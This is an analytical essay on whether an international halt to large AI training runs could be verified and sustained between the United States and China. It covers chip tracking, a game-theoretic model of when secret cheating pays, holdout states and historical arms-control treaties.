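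Past cases suggest that insiders may expose a secret programme late or only by chance. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet germ weapons programme 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and the United States learned of much of Iraq's biological programme only because of a family quarrel. A small AI project would also employ fewer people who might talk.

The United States would probably find it harder to watch China in this way than China would to watch the United States. American companies, journalists and local governments publish a great deal about data centres, and an American employee could expose a secret project by going to a newspaper. During the Cold War, American officials believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. The United States and China could have the same dispute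 over AI.

### Is a halt easier to verify than limits on use?

A halt on large training runs is easier to verify than most limits on how people use AI, because inspectors have to establish only whether a large run is taking place, not what the model is for. The halt would cover both military and civilian runs, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart, which removes much of what puts AI in the dead zone. Inspections could still expose secrets, because the same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

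Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the interwar powers. Governments that could not tell military from civilian vehicles could have banned the manufacture of both. Spies could probably have checked this ban without inspectors, but every country would have had to do without cars and lorries. Switching off all AI chips, the equivalent today, would be the easiest halt to verify, but it would do more damage as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

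The MIRI draft and Plan A would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one, even though both consist of the same basic arithmetic. This is a narrower problem than judging whether a model has a military purpose, and the limits on data flow would partly solve it. By contrast, Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI weapons as only very slightly verifiable today and expect limited improvement after five years of work. Weapons move around, and armies are especially unwilling to let a rival examine them.

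A halt loses some of this advantage if it has to cover more than large training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that the size of a run is unlikely to remain a good enough measure of danger, because developers can make an existing model more capable by training it further or letting it compute longer when it answers. Inspectors would then have to examine smaller jobs, which look more like ordinary use. To check restrictions on research, they would have to rely mainly on people.

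### What better algorithms and distributed training change

Suppose building a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100s and better algorithms divide that number by three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use for their treaty. After a little over two years, it would take fewer than 10,000, and satellites might no longer find the site. After a little over four, it would take fewer than 1,000.

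Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could have the same effect sooner. A state might not need any single site large enough to spot by satellite. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. Better distributed training would also weaken the limits on data flow, which rely on large runs needing fast connections.

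These trends affect some checks more than others. The number of chips a violation requires matters less if inspectors already monitor each chip, although they have more sites to cover and more potential violators to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and guarding known ones should remain possible as violations require fewer chips, but that finding hidden chips eventually becomes impractical. Secret factories for advanced chips are not feasible today, and even later they should be easier to find than a small hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider whether a state could use ordinary computer chips or gaming hardware instead, so their conclusion may be too optimistic.

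Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to verify rules on data centres, even assuming rapid progress in algorithms and efficient distributed training. But monitoring equipment can check only the chips that inspectors attach it to. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a halt that begins with a nearly complete inventory of chips than for one that relies on finding secret sites later.

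Governments could start that inventory before they agree on a halt. If each country registered new chips as they left the factory, the unregistered stock would stop growing, and inspectors would have fewer chips to search for when a halt began. Each government could keep its own register at home, which would reveal nothing to its rival at first. But neither side could be confident in the other's figures until it had compared them with factory records and looked inside some of the buildings.

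## How long could a pause last before secret cheating paid?

Inspectors can protect a state only if it has time to act on what they find. The response window is the time a state has to detect a breakout and respond before the breakout becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause that both sides keep and finds that this window shrinks as the pause goes on.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months, but safety research continues and companies keep installing chips. The pause begins when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research. Gan assumes that the leader, at full speed, would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

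### Catching up with a rival that has stopped

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because most of the follower's progress comes from the leader. It copies published methods, trains its models on answers from the leader's models and perhaps steals secrets. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy and the follower has to rely on its own research.

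Suppose, as a simplified example, that the leader is 100 points ahead. Each month the follower closes 13.3% of the remaining gap by copying and another 3.3 points by its own research. It starts at 16.7 points a month, a speed that would close the gap in six months if it lasted. After six months, 31 points remain and the speed has fallen to 7.5 points a month. The follower draws level after about 12 months. The general formula for the catch-up time is

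*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month (0.133 here) and *u* is how much faster copying is than the follower's own research at the start (4 times here).

Gan takes China's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The lag is well supported, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The catch-up time is a judgment. Gan infers from it that copying initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress, a share nobody has measured.

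*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP estimate that gives a rough check on how much copying matters. In that estimate, the American lead would be about 13 months instead of 6.5 if Chinese companies did not train on American models' answers. But if the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months, the same estimate Scher and colleagues use for China.

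### Why the window shrinks

Neither side's models improve during the pause, so the gap stays at 100 points. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after one year therefore does its own research twice as fast as it could have at the start, and one that starts after two years does it four times as fast. In the simplified example, the catch-up time falls to 8.2 months after one year and 5.2 after two. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research also speeds up while it is catching up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

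An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later. If inspectors take ten months to find a breakout, the leader can still restart ahead of a follower that began cheating on the first day, but a follower that began a year into the pause would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the inspectors found out.

### What each side gains by cheating

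Gan gives both states the same payoffs.

| Outcome for the state | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race openly | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values come from a few simpler ones. Each state values survival at 1 and strategic control over its rival at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Keeping the pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

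This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states would race. With monitoring, a state that catches its rival cheating can restart its own programme. That threat is believable because the state values an open race at 1.0 and waiting at only 0.6.

### Two limits on monitoring

A cheater gets 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and 3.2 if not. If *p* is the chance that the rival catches it in time, cheating is worth

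*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2.

The expected payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when *p* is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Such a low chance is enough to deter cheating because the cheater would gain only 0.7 if it succeeded but lose 1.5 if it failed.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average rate per month at which it would expose a breakout. The chance of exposing one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32%, monitoring has to satisfy

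*m* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032. Monitoring at that rate would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout, but would have a 32% chance of exposing one within the first 12 months.

The other limit is cost. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each state 27 × *m*. The deal is worth 1.5 more to each than an open race, so neither will pay more than that:

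*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.

The two limits are equal when the response window, *w*, is 6.89 months (0.383 / *w* = 0.0556). With any shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either state gains from the deal.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the deal after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
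| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The deal can hold as long as it is worth at least 1.0, the value of an open race. It meets that condition until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. After that, the two governments could still deter each other from cheating, but they would rather race than accept what deterrence requires. Even before month 18.9, the deal might not hold, because both governments will race if each expects the other to.

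#### Why a breakout would often succeed

If monitoring has only a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time, a state that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Such monitoring protects the other side only as long as the potential cheater weighs the risks and rewards as assumed in the model. A government that overrates its ability to hide, or wants victory more than its rival realises, may cheat and will probably succeed.

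Protecting against a government like that would cost far more. At the start of the pause, if a state spent its entire gain from the deal, 1.5, on monitoring, the chance of exposing a breakout in time would rise to only 49%. A 90% chance would cost 5.2, more than three times that gain. Monitoring would have to become much cheaper before a state could rely on it to stop a breakout as well as discourage one.

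### What moves the date

Gan changes the example in several ways.

| Change | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

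In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third in Gan's simulations. Gan applies this cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the deal's value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both sides will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

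Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the necessary window to 3.45 months. The model then stops at month 31.8 because less time remains in the pause than a cheater would need. Doubling the cost raises the window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

Each month the leader needs to restart development shortens the agreement by about four months. Gan treats each state as a single decision-maker that receives only true alarms, which both sides can see. A real president would have to judge ambiguous intelligence, perhaps while companies or allies argued for waiting, and this could delay the restart. A false alarm could also lead a president to end a pause that both sides were keeping. Forethought worries that presidents will change and support for a pause will fade, so a new government might hesitate to carry out the response its predecessor had threatened.

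A government that signs the agreement may not control everyone who could break it. A company or military agency could have its own reasons to cheat, even if cheating would hurt the country as a whole.

### What if the payoffs are wrong?

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative. If the follower thinks each chance of catastrophe is half as large (5%, 10% and 20%), the same formulas give it a value of 2.65 for keeping the pause, 3.7 for an unanswered breakout and 1.6 for an open race. Deterring it now requires a 50% chance of timely exposure, but it will give up at most 1.05 in value for monitoring. The necessary window rises to 17.8 months, and no deal is possible even on the first day. The model therefore gives another reason why a government that underestimates the danger can prevent an agreement.

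When Gan puts much higher risks, taken from the simulations, into the game, an open race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather wait than race against a cheater, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to become believable, and the deal can hold from then until month 10.4. Something else would have to keep the pause going for the first six months. In a milder version, in which a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat works immediately, but the two sides gain so little from pausing that the deal lasts only until month 0.1.

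When cheating becomes worthwhile also depends on how much control each side expects to have after an open race. If the leader expected 55% instead of half, the follower would have less to lose by cheating, and the date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

The cost of monitoring is also an assumption, and it includes only the resources spent. Gan leaves out the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors expose military secrets. A government that feared this would accept less monitoring, so the deal would fail sooner or never start.

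### How fast does computing power grow?

Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The combined peak performance of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but their capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's figures. A leading company can also grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

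If AI agents do most of the research in a secret project, their capacity is probably the best guide. In the 100-point example, the deal lasts about 17 months at Gan's rate, somewhat less than in the full model. It lasts about 25 months if computing power doubles every nine months, and about 15 if it grows 4.6-fold a year. So Gan's rate is reasonable for now but may be too fast for the 2030s. Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly, partly because the latest generation of Nvidia chips brought an unusually large gain. It also estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time the company needs to prepare its next expansion.

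#### A cap on chip production

Growing computing power shrinks the window, so a cap on chip production could extend the deal as much as better inspections could. If factories kept making chips at the mid-2026 rate, the world's stock would grow by roughly its present size each year. It would take three years to quadruple, compared with one year in Gan's model. The deal in the main example fails once computing power has grown about ninefold, which would take about eight years under such a cap. If nobody made new chips, growth in computing power would no longer shrink the window.

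Even under a cap on chips, better algorithms could shorten the time before secret cheating became worthwhile. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold each year, which would help a cheater about as much as recent chip growth has. A cap on chips would therefore need limits on research too.

Forethought proposes banning new computing capacity and chip factories, then raising AI capability slowly through better software, mainly because governments can easily allow more chips later but will be reluctant to destroy chips they already have. It concedes that software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Very large models whose reasoning people can read may also be safer than smaller models with more advanced but less readable methods. China would also object to freezing the American lead in chips.

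Tracking chips would help even without a cap. In Gan's scenario, the cheater secretly runs its whole national programme on all its usual chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's supporters think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. With only the remaining 1.5%, the follower in the 100-point example would do its own research at about an eighth of its normal speed. It would need 26 months to catch up, even if it copied as fast as before. If every new chip also went to a monitored site, the hidden stock would not grow and the window would not shrink. The greater danger would then be that a state deceived inspectors about how it was using its declared chips.

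### Is a temporary lead decisive?

In Gan's game, a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader can still win the race after that. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and gets ahead while the leader waits the full 36 months. At the same level of capability, however, the follower's research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

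If finishing first were all that mattered, this follower would gain nothing by cheating. The main example therefore applies only if a state can use a short lead to do something valuable, such as disabling its rival's data centres. Fearon's argument that no AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power is a reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive between the United States and China. But a leader that is unsure whether it would be will still want to respond to a breakout before the follower overtakes it.

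The leader can cheat too. Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond, even though the leader's computing power is also growing. If the follower's window shrinks as well, and 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause would be enough for a decisive lead, the deal can hold only until month 12.4 of the pause.

Near-equal rivals have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. No deal would then be possible at Gan's cost of monitoring, though one could start at half the cost. Between rivals with equal models, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so the result depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive:

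| Lead that would be decisive, in months of full-speed progress | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | Never |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 22.8 |

China would be more likely to accept terms that let it catch up, but those terms would give each side less time to respond to a breakout.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's long pause runs from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the deal in Gan's main example. But computing power grows much more slowly in Plan A than in Gan's model. Forethought quotes a range for 2034 to 2040 equivalent to 1.3-fold to twofold growth a year. In the 100-point example, the deal would last about 34 months with twofold growth and more than eight years with 1.3-fold growth. A five-year pause could therefore be possible, considering chip growth alone.

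Other features of Plan A make its pause harder to keep. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, and AI research is public, so the two countries are much closer to equal than in Gan's main example. Plan A's pause also begins when AI is already as good as the best human experts, which is the level at which Gan's model ends. In the model, research at that level is ten times as fast as at the start of the model's pause, with the same computing power.

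Forethought warns that a secret project might then build superintelligence within a week. It could start with published techniques that regulators had judged too dangerous for companies to use. Monitoring would have to detect a breakout after 18 days on average, instead of 31 months, to have a 32% chance of exposing it within a week. At Gan's prices, this would cost about 30 times what each side gains from the deal. Plan A would therefore need constant automatic monitoring at a tiny fraction of Gan's assumed cost, and a response within hours or days. The plan relies on equipment inside every monitored data centre and a threat to destroy a cheater's chips.

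The scenario's short stop in 2029 is much closer to the pause that Gan models, because it lasts about a year and comes before most of the new computing power exists. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

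Governments could agree on a shorter pause and extend it only if they could still respond to a breakout in time. Gan suggests scheduling the restart earlier or making the detection standard stricter as the pause goes on. Each extension would reopen bargaining over terms, but both sides would also have more to lose by cheating if they expected further extensions.

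## Could an agreement survive states that stay out or leave?

Even if the United States and China both kept to a halt, it could fail because of a holdout, a state that stays outside the agreement. MIRI accepts that one reckless project in a country that had not signed could undo everyone else's restraint. Members can also become outsiders by withdrawing.

### Why a halt rewards outsiders

When the leading countries stop, racing becomes more attractive to countries that had little chance of winning. Suppose a third country has a 2% chance of building superintelligence first while the United States and China are racing. It values success at 100, its project would cost 10, and it ignores the danger of losing control. Racing is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so it does not try. If the United States and China stop and its chance rises to 40%, racing is worth 40 − 10 = 30.

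A coalition can make racing less likely to succeed, punish it, or reward membership. If withholding chips cuts a country's chance of success to 30%, racing is still worth 20. Suppose membership is worth 5 and the coalition threatens a penalty of 30. The country joins only if it thinks the penalty is more than 50% likely. If the coalition can cut the country's chance to 12%, racing is worth only 2, less than membership, and the country joins without any threat.

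States outside the agreement could also gain researchers and business. AI researchers who can no longer do their work at home may move abroad, and a holdout would not need many of them. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to build a leading model, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI treaty from If Anyone Builds It. Companies in outside countries could undercut those that had to pay for inspections, and MIRI expects the disadvantaged companies to lobby their own governments against joining.

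A halt hinders states outside the agreement in one way because, as in Gan's model, they soon run out of advances to copy from a leader that has stopped. Scher and colleagues do not know how long the next developer would then take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI argues that a halt can work without universal membership if its members control the supply of chips. The core members would be the United States, China and the countries that host key suppliers, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Outsiders could then not buy advanced AI chips or the machines to make them. They also could not rent chips for forbidden training, because members would keep their own in monitored data centres. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. The If Anyone Builds It draft would also require permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips,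 including those in phones and laptops.

Chip production figures support this argument. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A country without China's industry would be much less likely to replace the supply chain.

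Washington could also cut off much of the world's rented computing by regulating a few firms. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which tracks who owns the chips, not where they are. But American companies often build data centres abroad, and a government that hosted a large one could refuse to join the halt and seize the chips.

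#### If China stays out

The argument fails if the holdout is China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that its working chips are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

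Seven per cent is still far too much to allow under a halt. The MIRI draft's thresholds are based on a speed at which 16 H100s take about two years to reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At that speed per chip, the Horinger site could reach the ceiling in three and a half hours and perform a thousand times as many operations, 10²⁷, in about five months. Colossus 2 would need ten days to perform 10²⁷. Horinger would be slower in practice, partly because Huawei's software is less mature, but China would not need to be fast if the United States had stopped.

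*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. The totals are also uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but presented only the order of magnitude as reliable. IFP later estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, of which Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million from data centres abroad. Washington could quickly cut off access to the rented chips, but it could not take back the ones already in China.

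The threat to cut off chips also weakens once a government has carried it out. Analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware expected Nvidia's share of China's market for AI processors to fall to about 8%, from 66% in 2024, because of American restrictions and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips. And the threat works only if sellers are willing to give up the sales. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Since January, the United States has been willing to consider applications to sell these chips to China.

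It is also unclear how weak outsiders would have to be before members felt safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States must be before it can safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Members of a halt could face the same uncertainty about every holdout, and some might use it as a reason to resume development.

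### If dangerous AI needs fewer chips

Better algorithms would weaken chip controls as well as inspections. The table shows how many H100s an outsider would need to match, in five months, what 10²⁷ operations can achieve now. The middle column assumes that the compute needed falls threefold each year, the rate used in the MIRI draft. The last column assumes that algorithms improve at a quarter of that speed, because the leading laboratories would have stopped.

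| Years into the halt | Research at the past rate | Research at a quarter of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 27,000 |
| 8 | 12 | 9,000 |
| 16 | Fewer than 1 | 1,000 |

Nobody knows whether the past rate could last for eight years. If it did, by then an outsider would need fewer than the 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. At the slower rate, chip controls would still restrain most countries after 16 years, though not a country that had kept a large data centre. A single invention could also save an outsider years of work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

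MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage with better algorithms. This is plausible because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but a halt might have to last for decades. The draft therefore forbids members and their citizens from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved to a holdout to continue it would risk arrest. Members could enforce this against well-known scientists who wanted to come home, but could do little about a holdout's own graduates working from papers that are already public.

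### Benefits, payments and the Montreal Protocol

MIRI proposes that the coalition give new members access to its computing clusters, and that richer members help poorer ones with technology and the costs of monitoring. Members could keep these promises at little expense. But access to AI is a weak reward while anyone can download capable models for free, so the useful part of the offer is the computing power to run them.

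States might also join to gain influence. The If Anyone Builds It draft gave ten of the fifteen seats on the treaty's council to elected members from different regions. The two-member council in the later MIRI draft would probably decide faster, but India or France would have less reason to accept its decisions.

Sharing technology has risks. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. A country that received AI chips as a reward for joining could keep them and leave. Payments can also encourage a state to start a dangerous project so that others will pay it to stop. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium.

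The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of rewards and penalties working together. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect, and later stopped exporting to them. Countries that stayed out therefore risked losing both supplies and customers. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports.

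The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, which did not satisfy China or India. In 1990 the richer members agreed to pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals through a fund of $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

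Members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reasons to carry out its trade threat, because import bans protected their companies from competitors that could still use cheap CFCs. MIRI's proposal to ban imports of AI services from outsiders would protect members' companies in the same way. But a ban on chip exports costs the exporting country money, so its companies will press the government to relax it.

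The ozone problem was easier in two other ways. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, whereas no substitute offers a state what it hopes to gain from superintelligence. Minor cheating also did little harm. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again and the ozone layer continued to recover, but a halt to AI development might not survive a comparable lapse.

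### Sanctions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States often impose sanctions but find it hard to keep them up. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998, then lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008, the main exporters of nuclear technology made an exception to their rules so that they could trade with India.

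MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that seeks a dangerous technology. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has been under heavy UN sanctions since. The sanctions made it poorer but did not disarm it, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. An AI holdout could likewise find a patron, especially if the United States and China fell out. Sanctions also cut the trade that gives members influence over the target, and may convince it that it needs the forbidden technology to survive.

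The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's wider record is better. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Five states had tested nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined and left. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991.

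Some people call the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a success because far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, while others call it a failure because the number has nearly doubled since 1968, to nine. Comparing that number with Kennedy's forecast may exaggerate the treaty's effect, because many countries that could have built a bomb might never have wanted one.

Alliances explain part of the difference. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and the United States could threaten allies that wanted their own. South Korea cancelled its planned purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after the United States warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance. American pressure also ended Taiwan's secret weapons work in 1988. India, Israel and Pakistan had no comparable American nuclear guarantee.

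Washington could put similar pressure on many of the countries that might want to build advanced AI after a halt. Its threat would be believable only if it was willing to damage an alliance over AI, and would matter only if the ally still trusted American protection. The United States kept its nuclear weapons and promised to defend its allies with them. Under a halt it would have no superintelligence to defend them with, so it would have to promise instead to stop anyone who tried to build one.

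MIRI wants countries to adhere to a halt at least as well as they have to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that would not be enough if MIRI is right about the danger. The world has lived with nine nuclear states because they have not used the weapons since 1945, whereas on MIRI's account a single holdout that built superintelligence would be fatal to everyone.

### Force as a last resort

If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the MIRI draft allows members to use cyber operations or military force against facilities that are developing superintelligence. According to MIRI's summary, the attackers would have to limit harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work had ended. Members would also agree not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression.

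A state that has not signed the treaty would not have agreed to any of this, and the treaty cannot take away its rights. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, anyone who broke the training limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence. A country could therefore expose itself to attack by training a model no more capable than those available for download in 2025, although the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. In the later draft, the council reviews each attack but acts only by consensus between the United States and China, so either country could stop it from condemning that country's own attacks.

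Whether members would carry out the threat depends mostly on the target. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But in 1994 the American government considered striking North Korea's main nuclear site and held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. The threat is therefore most believable against states that cannot hit back hard, and would be much less believable against Russia, India or another nuclear-armed country.

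Attacks can also make the problem worse. Iraq responded to the 1981 raid with a larger and more secret weapons programme, though Syria never rebuilt its reactor after it was bombed. After an attack on a data centre, a government might divide its remaining chips among small hidden sites, which would be hard to find and would become more useful as algorithms improved. Even so, a coalition that ruled out force would have no way to stop a holdout willing to live with sanctions.

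#### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", a threat of mutual sabotage between states. Holdouts would matter less under this arrangement, because nobody would have to sign anything. To keep a conflict small, the three also recommend agreeing on the order in which threats would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the threat of attack works only if each power already believes that its rivals fear superintelligence enough to carry it out. Otherwise, it will see no reason to stop. A government that thinks the danger of superintelligence is a hoax might not take the threat seriously until missiles had been launched.

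Better defences could also remove the milder options. Cyberattacks might fail if AI helped a developer find and fix its own security flaws, and better surveillance could expose saboteurs. Rivals would then have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, doubt that governments could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence or rely on one attack to set it back far enough.

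Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war. Some of deterrence's weaknesses are reasons to prefer a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, a numerical limit defines what is forbidden, and inspectors can check a suspicion before anyone acts on it. But inspectors can enter a data centre in a state outside the treaty only if its government lets them in, so the coalition would be about as uncertain about that state as it would be under deterrence.

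### When members leave

The MIRI draft requires a member to give twelve months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to help inspectors make sure that it could not build superintelligence afterwards. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a departing member to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or have them disabled. That requirement is much stricter than the three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

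A small country might obey a rule that it give up its chips before leaving. The United States or China would probably leave because it wanted to resume development or feared that another state had, so it would have little reason to comply. North Korea did not respect even the Non-Proliferation Treaty's simpler rule, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before the three months ran out, then announced in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day.

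#### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 had no end date. It eliminated nearly 2,700 American and Soviet missiles and lasted 31 years. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it with a new missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended that August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

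American officials also complained about China, which had never been a party to the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles that it would have forbidden. A halt between Washington and Beijing could come under the same strain if a third country kept advancing. That country could end the halt without reaching superintelligence, if it looked close enough that a member left. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

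#### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and put about two thirds of its uranium-enriching centrifuges into storage. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium close to the level used in bombs.

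The Iran nuclear deal had been in effect for a little over two years when President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it. President Barack Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate, but Senate approval might not have saved it. Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5.

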